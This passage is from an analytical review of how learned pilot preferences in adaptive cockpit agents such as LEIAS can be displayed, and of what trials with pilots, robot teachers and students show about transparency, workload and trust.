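The paper gives several conflicting accounts of what the pilot wanted and what the agent learned. A table lists different preferences for each sensor. In the description of the experiment, the scripted pilot follows a single rule and expects a warning whenever the error is 9 or more. The discussion of the results and the scores quoted there add two more versions.

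| Where in the paper | GPS | Lidar | Inertial unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of preferences | Warn at level 1, not at level 2 | Warn at both levels | Warn at neither level |
| Scripted pilot's rule | Warn from level 2 up | Warn from level 2 up | Warn from level 2 up |
| Discussion of results | Warns more at lower errors | Warns at both levels | Warns mainly at higher errors |
| Quoted score for "Warn Low" | None | −1.00 | 0.95 |

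The most striking problem is that the agent's quoted scores contradict the table of preferences. In the table, the pilot wants lidar warnings at both levels and inertial warnings at neither, but the scores weigh strongly against low-level lidar warnings and strongly in favour of low-level inertial ones.

Somebody may have swapped the two labels. If 0.95 belonged to lidar and −1.00 to the inertial unit, both scores would match the table of preferences. But this guess would not explain the scripted pilot's rule, under which "Warn Low" should be negative for every sensor. The paper also mentions three learning scenarios, so perhaps different runs used different scripts and the text mixes them together.

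The paper also describes the colours in two ways. On the basic display, red means an alert and green means none. On the experimental screen, green means no alert, white means a level 1 alert and red means a level 2 alert. A pilot who had learned the two-colour code would not know what a white section meant. A level 1 band in which the agent will warn would be white under the three-colour code but red under the two-colour code.

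A reader therefore can't check the published scores against a single statement of what the pilot wanted, though this doesn't prove that the agent learned badly. The panel of numbers may also be hard to read. The people who built the system published a reading of it that contradicts their own table, and a pilot with a few seconds to spare may not do better.

The GPS preference in the table is also odd because it describes a pilot who wants to hear about small errors but not about larger ones. It is hard to imagine a pilot wanting this, though it may be a good test of whether the software can learn any pattern. LEIAS can learn this preference because it treats the two bands separately, so an acceptance at level 1 has no effect at level 2.

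A designer could require an agent that warns about an error of one size to also warn about larger ones. Each sensor would then have three possible settings instead of four, and the three sensors together would have 27 combinations instead of 64. The display would also be simpler, because one mark on each bar could show the size of error at which warnings begin, and Carla would not have to compare pairs of scores to find it.

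### What the experiment tested

In each of the experiment's learning trials, the software introduced a random sensor error and the agent decided whether to warn. It gained a point if its decision matched the scripted pilot's preference and lost one if it did not. In the testing trials, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety threshold, which showed where the agent had learned to start warning. The team then ran the trained agent in X-Plane, a flight simulator, including flights in which it switched sensors by itself without pilot input.

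Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's alert preferences and adapted to them. This is believable because the task was easy. The agent had six yes-or-no preferences to learn, and a script gave it consistent answers. Real pilots forget to answer, change their minds and reject warnings because they are busy. Repeated warnings also don't burden a script, but under the illustrative rule a pilot would have to sit through a warning and reject it 15 times in a row before its score reached −1.00, to two decimal places.

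Unlike a real pilot, the script could also mark a silence as right or wrong, because it had access to the size of the error. Ben, in flight, may not know that there was anything to warn him about. In the design Ganeriwala and colleagues describe, the reward follows the pilot's answer to a warning, but in the experiment it followed every decision, including decisions to stay silent. The agent therefore had more feedback than it would get in a cockpit, and the results don't show how well it would learn without the extra feedback.

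The experiment didn't test the display. No pilot looked at the bars and predicted the next warning, noticed a wrong preference or tried to change one. The paper cites earlier research in which transparency or learning people's preferences increased trust. That research gives a reason to expect a benefit from LEIAS but didn't measure one. The study does show that an agent can learn alert preferences from yes-or-no feedback, and that its developers can put the result on a screen while the aircraft flies.

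Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, who worked on both agents, is now working on the human side with Meredith Carroll, a professor of aviation human factors. They lead TRANSCEND, a three-year NASA-funded project on learning-enabled safety systems in general. They say in Florida Tech's *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems* (May 2025) that engineers judge a system trustworthy if it performs as designed, while operators rely on a system that performs as they expect. LEIAS has been tested against the engineers' standard. TRANSCEND plans to use flight simulators, and Florida Tech's *TRANSCEND Technical Challenge Areas* page lists simulation studies with human participants, but it gives no results from them and does not mention the LEIAS display.

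## In what other forms can a learned preference be shown, and do people understand them?

The LEIAS display shows the agent's scores for each action, and no published test shows whether pilots understand them. Like Carla, people who teach robots can't see what the machine has learned, so robotics researchers have tested several other forms of display. Losey argues in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that people teach better when they know what the robot has and hasn't learned, because they can then concentrate on what it still gets wrong.

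A table of values like the one in LEIAS shows which action the agent favours but not why, and it doesn't cover situations outside the table. Most robotics researchers instead describe a preference with a reward function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. The formula usually multiplies each relevant factor, such as how close a robot arm comes to a laptop, by a weight. The agent estimates the weights from what people choose or demonstrate, and can then apply them to new choices.

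### One pilot's diversions, shown in three forms

Suppose an agent helps Ben choose an airport when he can't land at his destination. It scores each airport from 0 to 1 for nearness and for company facilities, such as the airline's own engineers and ground staff. Airport A scores 0.8 for nearness and 0.2 for facilities, while Airport B scores 0.4 and 0.9.

The agent has two hypotheses about Ben. Under hypothesis 1, nearness has a weight of 3 and facilities a weight of 1. Under hypothesis 2, the weights are the other way round. At first the agent has no reason to favour either, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. (A real agent would compare many more combinations of weights, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

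To get an airport's total, the agent multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It doesn't expect Ben to pick the higher total every time. Under the logistic choice model, the higher total is merely more likely to win, and a bigger gap makes this more certain:

chance of choosing B = e^(total for B) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

| | Total for A | Total for B | Chance that Ben chooses B |
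|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (nearness 3, facilities 1) | 2.6 | 2.1 | 38% |
| Hypothesis 2 (nearness 1, facilities 3) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 85% |

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a version of this model for people who choose between two movements of a robot arm.

Ben chooses B. That was more likely under hypothesis 2, whose probability therefore rises to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.38), or about 69 per cent. If he makes the same choice on another day, it rises to about 83 per cent. The agent could now show Carla what it has learned in any of these forms:

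| Form | What Carla sees | What she can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearness 1.3, company facilities 2.7 | Whether the agent is sure of these weights or has averaged two rival hypotheses |
| A rule in words | "Prefers company facilities" | How strong the preference is, and that the agent still gives the opposite a 17 per cent chance |
| Sample behaviour | "Between A and B: B" | Why the agent would choose B, and what it would do with a different pair |

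The weights in the table are averages across the two hypotheses, each counted according to its probability. They also depend on the scales the designer chose. If nearness ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would be 0.13 and the agent would behave as before, but Carla might conclude that nearness hardly mattered.

The rule in words is the quickest to read, but it leaves out the most uncertainty. Suppose the next diversion is a choice between airport C (0.9 for nearness, 0.3 for facilities) and airport D (0.3 and 0.6). Carla has read "prefers company facilities", so she expects Ben's agent to favour D. But hypothesis 2 gives D only a 57 per cent chance, and hypothesis 1 gives it 18 per cent. The average, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is 51 per cent. The agent can barely predict which airport Ben would choose, and Carla can't tell this from the rule. "Probably puts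 company facilities ahead of nearness (83 per cent, from two diversions)" would be longer but would represent the agent's uncertainty more fairly.

Even the 83 per cent holds only if one of the two hypotheses is right. Ben may have chosen B both times for its longer runway. The agent doesn't score runway length, so it has attributed his choices to the facilities. With a list of weights, Carla might at least notice that runway length is missing.

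### All the weights, or a simpler summary?

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish displays that describe the factors and their weights from displays that demonstrate behaviour. A display of factors can include every weight or only the most important few. It can also combine several factors into one broader idea, which they call an abstraction. For diversions, "passenger convenience" might cover hotel rooms, onward flights and ground staff. This shortens the display, but Carla could no longer tell which of the three had determined the choice.

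They also warn that people may understand every weight and still be unable to predict what the agent will do, so they propose testing understanding in several ways. In some tests, people say which factors matter and how much. In others, they choose as the agent would or produce the best plan by its standards. Carla might correctly say that facilities outweigh nearness and still get C and D wrong.

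Sanneman and Shah later compared a range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of factors grew, people understood the reward function less well and reported a higher workload. Showing the weights directly was effective with both few and many factors, though showing all or nearly all of them was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other type of explanation except direct information, and with many factors they were also associated with lower workload. A designer therefore has little reason to replace the plain weights when there are only two factors, but an abstraction may be worthwhile when there are ten.

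A good abstraction has to be short and still let people predict the agent's scores. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measure these two qualities separately in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Complexity is how many bits of information about the factors the explanation keeps. Distortion is the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict the score.

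Two equally simple labels can differ in how well they help a pilot guess an airport's total. Suppose four airports are equally likely to come up, with totals of 3.1, 2.9, 1.4 and 1.2. Naming the exact airport takes two bits. Labelling it "good" or "poor" takes one bit, and a pilot who guesses the average of each group will be off by 0.1 every time, so the distortion is 0.01. Labelling it "east" or "west" also takes one bit, but if the eastern airports have totals of 3.1 and 1.4 and the western ones 2.9 and 1.2, the pilot will be off by 0.85 every time and the distortion will be about 0.72.

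The experiment worked in much the same way. People saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1, on a heat map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, while others grouped them by row or column, which kept the map simple but made it misleading. Participants ranked the factors by importance and drew the best route they could. The analysis included 45 of the 51 participants.

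When the values were scattered at random, higher distortion correlated with worse rankings (−0.83) and worse routes (−0.68), and higher complexity correlated with more workload (0.53). When the values decreased smoothly from one square, higher distortion again correlated with poorer understanding, but the correlation between complexity and workload was only 0.23 and could have been due to chance. In a second study, which used colours instead of positions, distortion no longer predicted how well people planned. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated pictures may have been the cause, which would mean that a sound abstraction can still fail if the designer draws it badly.

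These people had no time limit and took about 20 minutes on average. The results are a reasonable guide to what Carla might absorb before takeoff, but a much weaker guide to what she might absorb from a glance during an approach.

### Rules in words, from templates and language models

Sentences can also describe what the agent has failed to learn. Suppose the diversion airports Ben chooses vary widely in distance. His choices alone don't show whether he doesn't care about distance or does care but had other things on his mind.

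A robot has the same difficulty when someone guides its arm past a laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with this by measuring how much each factor varies between demonstrations and comparing the result with simulations in which the robot either pursued or ignored that factor. If a factor varies about as much as an ignored one would, the robot puts the factor's name into a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

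Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: without any guidance, after carrying out the movement it had learned so far, or after naming the factor it was unsure about. On average, the robot improved only when it named the factor, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after showing its movement. The difference was statistically significant but small. The experimenters had also arranged for the robot always to name the right factor, and the learning method gave that factor extra weight in the new demonstrations, so the gain came from the sentence and the method together.

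*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same team, adds such sentences to choices between two movements. The robot starts with what it learned well from demonstrations, treats poorly taught factors as unknown, and gives irrelevant factors initial weights near zero. In simulation, this starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting point and the sentences each improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective.

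When the robot asks people to focus on one factor, it assumes that they ignore all the others, which would be a risk in a cockpit. Suppose Ben's agent asks him to think only about company facilities, and he chooses B over A. The probability of hypothesis 2 would rise from 50 to 57 per cent instead of 69, because the agent no longer counts the nearness he gave up. If Ben considered nearness anyway, as a pilot short of fuel should, the agent would draw the wrong conclusion from his answer.

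A language model could write more varied and natural sentences than a template, but a fluent explanation may not match what the agent has learned, and the reader can't easily tell. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A language model describes what the reward model seems to favour. The system then rewrites answers to test the description, observes how the reward model responds, and uses the results to train the language model. The paper reports that this method captures the reward model's preferences more faithfully than a single attempt by a language model.

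A similar check would work for diversions. To test "prefers company facilities", a program could cut B's facilities score from 0.9 to 0.2 and keep everything else the same. With the averaged weights, Ben's agent would switch from B to A, so the sentence is true of the agent. It may still be false of Ben, because if he chose B for its runway, the agent has learned the wrong preference.

The same calculation also gives a counterfactual, which states what would have to change for the agent to decide differently. For Ben's agent this would be "B, unless its facilities score fell below 0.4". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) compares several types of explanation and reports benefits for counterfactuals and shortcomings for confidence scores. Adding "83 per cent" to a rule may therefore help less than it seems to. Carla can also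 check a counterfactual, since she may know that B's engineers have gone home for the night.

### Examples of what the agent would do

To show sample behaviours, the agent applies its weights to a set of cases and displays the results. The designer must choose the cases. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, using a simulated self-driving car that balanced five factors, including distance from other cars and changes of speed.

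Their program looked for the traffic situations that would best help a viewer infer the car's weights. For a perfectly logical viewer, one example was enough, because every other set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. Real people don't notice slight differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of a less exact viewer. The best one assumed that people can't tell similar-looking paths apart.

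Of the 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check and were included in the study. After watching the examples, each person saw six new situations and predicted which of four paths the car would take. The best model led to better predictions than the single "logical" example did, but not significantly better than eight randomly selected examples (p = 0.23).

The reason was one-sided examples. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They predicted worse than people who had seen neither. When the researchers made sure the examples covered every type of manoeuvre, their method did beat random selection, but only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Simply showing more examples made no difference.

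Both of Ben's diversions went to B, so a display that replayed them would be one-sided in this way. Carla would learn more if it also included a case where nearness decides the choice. For example, with the averaged weights, the agent would choose C over an airport as far away as D that scored only 0.4 for facilities.

Examples can also show how a system's behavior has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then judged whether the resulting update had improved it. Some saw no demonstration. Others saw the old and new versions act in the same situation as before, in a random one, or in one chosen to show the most informative differences. Demonstrations in the chosen situations made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse.

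That is close to what Carla needs before takeoff. A display could search for a pair of airports where last month's agent would have chosen A and today's would choose B, and show her only that pair. She wouldn't have to compare two lists of weights, although one pair can't show how many other decisions have changed. Merker and colleagues' mug experiment suggests why the choice of example matters. Their robot just carried out what it had learned, and watching it didn't help people teach it better.

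### Questions that reveal what the agent has learned

People also draw conclusions from the questions an agent asks. If a robot offers a choice between carrying a plate high and carrying it low, people tend to assume it is unsure about height. If both movements end with the plate on the stack, they assume it already knows where the plate goes.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021), from Losey's group at Virginia Tech, turns this into a way of choosing questions. The robot first works out what it would do under its current estimate, and how much each factor would vary. It assumes that people expect its questions to resemble that behaviour, and that they remember only the last few questions. It then looks for the question with the highest value:

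value = information the robot expects to gain + λ × how strongly the question points people to what the robot has learned

The designer sets λ. At zero, the robot asks questions only to learn, which is efficient, but the questions can involve movements far from what it currently plans to do, so people may think it is confused. At very high values, it asks only to reveal what it has learned, and in simulation such a robot learned about as slowly as one that asked at random. Setting λ to 1 gave most of the benefit of both.

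In an online test, 50 people watched a robot ask revealing questions about three preferences and correctly identified which preferences it was unsure of. The team then ran two small studies with a real robot arm. In the first, ten people found questions that balanced learning and revealing easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only for learning. They were about equally satisfied with what the robot learned from each kind.

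The second study, with ten other people, tested whether they could judge the robot's progress. The experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who got the balanced questions noticed that it hadn't learned this but had learned the other two preferences. People who got the purely efficient questions were unsure about all three. In another task, the robot usually needed two to four answers. People who got balanced questions typically stopped teaching after about six, while those who got efficient questions kept going to the limit of 12.

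Ben's agent could usefully ask whether he'd rather have a very near airport with no facilities or a distant one with every facility. Choosing the distant one would raise the probability of hypothesis 2 from 83 to about 97 per cent, while choosing the near one would lower it to about 40 per cent. The question would also show Ben that the agent is still uncertain how he trades distance against facilities. It would not show him which preferences the agent treats as settled, unless both options reflected them.

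The pilot should get this question on the ground, because in flight it would interrupt him about a hypothetical airport. The robot studies also involved at most three preferences at a time, while LEIAS has six. The researchers expect questions that convey several preferences at once to become harder to interpret as the number grows.

### Maps of what a neural network attends to

Some agents have no list of factors to display. A neural network that works from camera images may have millions of internal values, none of which corresponds to "nearness". A saliency map can instead highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. A common way to compute it is to measure how much the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly.

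In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested such maps with 124 people who had no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the types of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the people who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars gave the most insight into subtler habits, such as the agent's apparent paranoia. Participants needed different explanations at different moments in the game.

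It makes sense that a map wasn't enough by itself. Carla could tell from a bright patch over a runway that the runway affected the network's decision, but not whether the network had treated it as long enough or too short, or whether Ben's past choices had influenced the decision.

Air-Guardian, a flight-control prototype from MIT, compares its network's saliency map with an eye tracker's record of where the pilot is looking. If the two differ enough, the software takes over some of the control. This could detect when a pilot is distracted, but the pilot doesn't have to read the map for it to work. Air-Guardian is therefore not evidence that pilots can understand such a map, let alone find a learned preference in it.

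### Augmented reality and touch

To look at any of these displays, the pilot has to look away from something else. An augmented reality headset can instead place markers in the wearer's view of the real scene, and a device worn on the body can signal by touch.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment that compares these options. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by pushing the arm to the right places. In one condition, they could judge what it had learned only from its movements. In another, a computer screen showed the positions the arm had learned, with green spheres where its confidence was high and red ones where it was low. In the third, a headset showed those positions in the workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the arm approached a position where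 its confidence was low.

To estimate its confidence, the robot trained several copies of its model from different random starting points. If the copies differed by more than a set amount on what to do next, the robot counted as unsure, and otherwise as confident. This reduces the uncertainty to a yes or no. The copies can also agree and be wrong, because they all learn from the same person. If Ben always clears warnings during busy descents, every copy could learn the same wrong lesson, and the display would still be green.

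People who could see only the arm's movements misjudged which chair leg it was working on 35 per cent of the time, and then corrected the wrong thing. Nobody made this mistake with the screen or the headset. The arm also learned more accurately with either display, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. Trust rose significantly only with the screen. Several people found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, while others disliked having to look away from the arm to read the screen. Nobody used the headset without the wristband, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

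*Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Habibian's dissertation, also describes a touch display wrapped around the robot arm, which helped people improve their teaching. That works because the teacher is already holding the arm. Pilots hold the controls, but in many airliners a shaking control column already warns of a stall, so a designer would have to make a signal of uncertainty about Ben's preferences feel completely different. Touch also can't easily convey what the agent is unsure about, so a squeeze on the wrist could prompt Carla to look at a display but couldn't replace it.

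### Reading a display while flying

The chair experiment gives the clearest evidence that an explicit display helps people understand a learning machine, but its participants had no task other than teaching. They could watch the arm, stop it and push it somewhere else, and they had given the lessons themselves minutes earlier. Carla would be reading about lessons that Ben gave weeks ago, perhaps without meaning to, so she would have less information than any of the people who taught the robots.

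Unlike most of these participants, pilots have practised reading instruments and already know why a diversion airport might be a good or bad choice. No study here shows whether these advantages make up for their lack of time.

The experiments in *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) come closer to cockpit conditions because they also varied how many tasks people had to do at once when they received the explanation. The results suggest a trade-off, since direct and complete information about the reward function adds to people's workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task, the circumstances and the user. An abstraction that works for university volunteers may leave out what a pilot would ask about.

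NASA's Intent Manager is an interface for an experimental autonomous flight system in which simple, predictable programs can overrule the rest to prevent a disaster. The poster *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* describes displays of the manoeuvres still available for avoiding the ground or another aircraft. The team, based at California State University, Northridge, also wants to lay the groundwork for a system that adapts to its operator, but these displays don't show anything the system has learned about a person. The poster proposes simulated flights with people, and scales for workload, handling and usability, but gives no results. None of those scales would measure whether operators can predict what the system will do next.

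## Do transparent displays help pilots, and what do they cost?

Two American trials tested explanations on professional pilots, though neither used a system that learned its pilots' preferences. Unlike most of the people who taught robots, these pilots had several things to do at once. In NASA's trial, pilots who got more explanation trusted the software more and checked it less. After the US Army's trial, the researchers recommended leaving the explanation off for most of a flight.

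### A diversion planner that gives its reasons

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators who find diversion airports for several aircraft at once. NASA was considering this job, which doesn't exist yet, as support for airliners with smaller crews. In each of six scenarios, the pilot had to land six aircraft under time pressure. For each aircraft, NASA's planner estimated the risk of landing at runways within 200 nautical miles and recommended the best one.

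The planner used three displays. The simplest gave the airport, runway, approach and distance. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55 per cent. The third also gave reasons, covering the route, the approach and the landing. With all three, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and charts the advice was based on and ask the planner about other airports.

Trust was highest with the fullest display and lowest with the plainest (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < .05). The display accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in trust left after removing consistent differences between pilots (calculated from the F value as (2 × 4.39) ÷ (2 × 4.39 + 22) = 0.29). This is a large effect, but the estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 pilots.

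Pilots also checked less. With the plainest display, they opened the weather or charts for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations. With the other two, they did so for 28 to 44 per cent (p = .015). How often they looked at other airports depended on the risk:

| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With chance of landing | With reasons as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (best option 80–100% likely to succeed) | 74% | 38% | 37% |
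| High risk (best option 40–65% likely to succeed) | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Once pilots could see the planner's risk estimate, they spent less effort on the safe cases and kept searching on the dangerous ones. The estimate seems to account for nearly all of this change, because adding reasons made no significant difference to checking or searching. Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots believed the estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best airport.

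The results don't support the claim in the abstract and conclusion that transparency also made pilots agree with the planner more often. Pilots followed 73 to 95 per cent of recommendations, depending on the condition, and the effect of transparency was not significant (p > .10). Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise.

A more serious limit is that the planner always recommended the best available option by its own risk estimate, so checking less saved time and did no obvious harm. If it had instead made 100 bad recommendations that pilots could catch only by opening the weather or charts, they would have looked into 62 to 65 of them with the plainest display, but only 28 to 44 with the fuller ones. To make up the difference, the explanation itself would have had to expose 18 to 37 more, and the trial can't show whether it would have.

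It is also unclear how well the pilots understood the planner. In an interview afterwards, one of them suggested that it make decisions in effectively the way it already did. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand wanted to give some factors, such as crosswinds or airport facilities, more weight to suit their own preferences. The planner could not account for such preferences, let alone learn them.

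### An Army panel that showed pilots their own workload

Vogl and colleagues tested a different kind of display in the Army trial that calculated workload from the pilot's tasks. Their 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop computer. They put out warning lights, retuned radios, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumped fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of these jobs, but it did them only about as well as a good novice.

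The transparent display had an extra panel showing the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a job or hand one back. It also let the pilot adjust, to some extent, how the automation made these decisions. The plain display had only an on/off switch for each job.

In Lyons's terms, the panel gave pilots transparency about the operator, since it showed them the software's estimate of their workload. This makes it closer to a display of learned preferences than NASA's planner was, since the planner explained only its own advice. But the estimate was not very personal, because the software would have given anyone doing the same tasks the same workload score.

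The trial also compared two ways of handing over a job. In voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced handovers, the automation made the handover and the pilot could not reverse it. Each pilot worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations of display and handover.

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and lowered comprehension and projection, the second and third stages of situation awareness (p = .005, η² = .29). It did not significantly increase trust (p = .098, η² = .11). Voluntary handovers increased trust (p = .002, η² = .34) and improved situation awareness (p < .001, η² = .58). η² is the same kind of effect size as the 0.29 for trust in NASA's trial.

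They therefore advise designers to use a plain display and ask for the pilot's consent to each handover. They would keep the explanatory panel for training, rehearsal, quieter phases of flight, or when the pilot asks for it. They would reserve forced handovers for emergencies, with a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to take back control.

### Did the panel make the work harder?

The published averages don't fit all of these conclusions. Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload into one statistical test, which can show that two displays differ but not which was better. Finding the better display requires looking at the individual measures. The figures below are averages across the two kinds of handover.

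| Measure | Plain display | Transparent display | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Transparent |
| Score for putting out warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Transparent |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Transparent |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Plain |
| Pilots' own rating of workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No real difference (p = .765) |

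The displays differed significantly on only two workload measures, multitasking and the warning lights, and pilots did better on both with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The multitasking score fell from −0.63 with the plain display to −0.80 with the transparent one, which means less workload, but they describe it as more. This mistake may come from the scoring.

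The text also says that the plain display improved projection, but the averages show the opposite. Mislabelled columns wouldn't explain this, because the text and the averages would then disagree on comprehension instead. The team's formula for telling the two displays apart also agrees with the averages, since it gives projection a negative weight and the plain display gets higher scores on the formula.

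On these figures, the panel helped pilots keep several jobs going and foresee what would happen next, without making them feel busier. Its clearest drawback was lower comprehension, which was tested partly by asking pilots which jobs the automation had recently been doing. The panel lowered the comprehension score from 0.70 to 0.57 with forced handovers, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 with voluntary ones.

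There is better evidence that asking for consent helps. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. This makes sense, because a pilot who has just thrown a switch has a good reason to remember it. But the voluntary condition also gave pilots general control of the switches, so the benefit may not come from the request for consent alone.

The finding on trust is weaker than it sounds. Pilots' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly between forced and voluntary handovers. The difference came from eye tracking, where the only individual measure to reach significance was the share of time pilots spent watching the fuel job while the automation did it. This averaged about 26 per cent with forced handovers and 13 per cent with voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust, but the automation did the fuel job imperfectly,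 so looking away could equally indicate complacency.

The evidence is therefore stronger for asking for consent than for hiding the panel, but both recommendations come from a simple simulation. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, explain that people who aren't pilots can easily learn the four tasks, which is part of the software's appeal to researchers. The trial therefore gives some evidence about how trained aviators divide their attention, but little about how they would use such a panel while flying an aircraft.

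### Helicopter crews and ship navigators

The German study *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) tested transparency in a more realistic military setting. The agent is an artificial copilot for a helicopter crew that also directs unmanned aircraft, and it adapts its help to the crew's workload. Roth and colleagues based its explanations on the three levels of the SAT model. In an experiment with human operators, situation awareness and performance both improved.

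These missions were complex and changed quickly, so a demanding task doesn't by itself make transparency harmful. What the display explains may matter more. The helicopter agent explained its help with the mission the crew was already working on. The Army panel explained when the automation would step in, which didn't help the pilot tune a radio or choose a fuel pump.

Ship navigators have a similar problem when software steers them clear of other vessels. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from such a system. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, though with a caveat about the time they needed to take in the information. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also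 reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload. Navigators often have minutes to decide, but Carla has seconds on an approach, so even a small delay could matter more to her.

According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), reviews of the field by Bhaskara, Sargent, van de Merwe and their colleagues indicate that transparency can be associated with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload.

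In work for a 2023 University of Toronto thesis, however, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects found in separate experiments and estimates how uncertain that average is. Transparency could still have real effects in individual experiments. If it helps in some and hurts in others, the average can be close to zero or too uncertain to support a conclusion.

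An average is of limited use to a cockpit designer anyway, since "transparency" can mean anything from a landing probability to a workload graph.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong can test whether explanations help people catch errors, which NASA's trial could not do. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of them and was right 75 per cent of the time. The basic display showed the weight given to each factor, such as fuel use or time to arrive. The fuller display also showed how the software had made its calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle.

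With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. These results don't contradict the doubts about the Army panel. The explanation reduced how much the students had to work out about rain's effect on each vehicle. They also made one decision at a time, with up to 25 seconds for each.

A display can help pilots make more correct decisions without helping them catch more of the software's errors. Suppose the software gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong. With a basic display, a pilot accepts 80 per cent of the right ones (60) and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones (15), making 75 correct decisions. With a fuller display, the pilot accepts 92 per cent of the right ones (69) but still rejects only 15 of the wrong ones. The pilot now makes 84 correct decisions but accepts ten wrong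 recommendations, as before.

Earlier experiments with the same kind of task had similar results. The student study cites two by Tatasciore and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy mainly because people accepted more good advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected bad advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency helped people reject bad advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was very reliable. They suggest that people may not look closely at explanations from software they expect to be right.

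This is a concern in aviation, where a system has to be right far more than 75 per cent of the time to be usable. A pilot might read the explanation carefully in the first week and hardly glance at it by the third month.

A confidence rating might help pilots decide when to look more closely. In the student study, some people also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They relied on it less when its confidence was lower, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and the rating didn't improve their decisions overall. The study also describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less inclined to follow it blindly, but many rejected all its low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

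The trust scores in these trials are therefore a poor guide to safety. Trust rose both in NASA's trial, where the advice was always sound by the planner's own estimate, and among students whose software was wrong a quarter of the time. A questionnaire can't show whether that extra trust was deserved. To find out, researchers have to count how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, and report the two separately.

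### Less on the screen, or only on request

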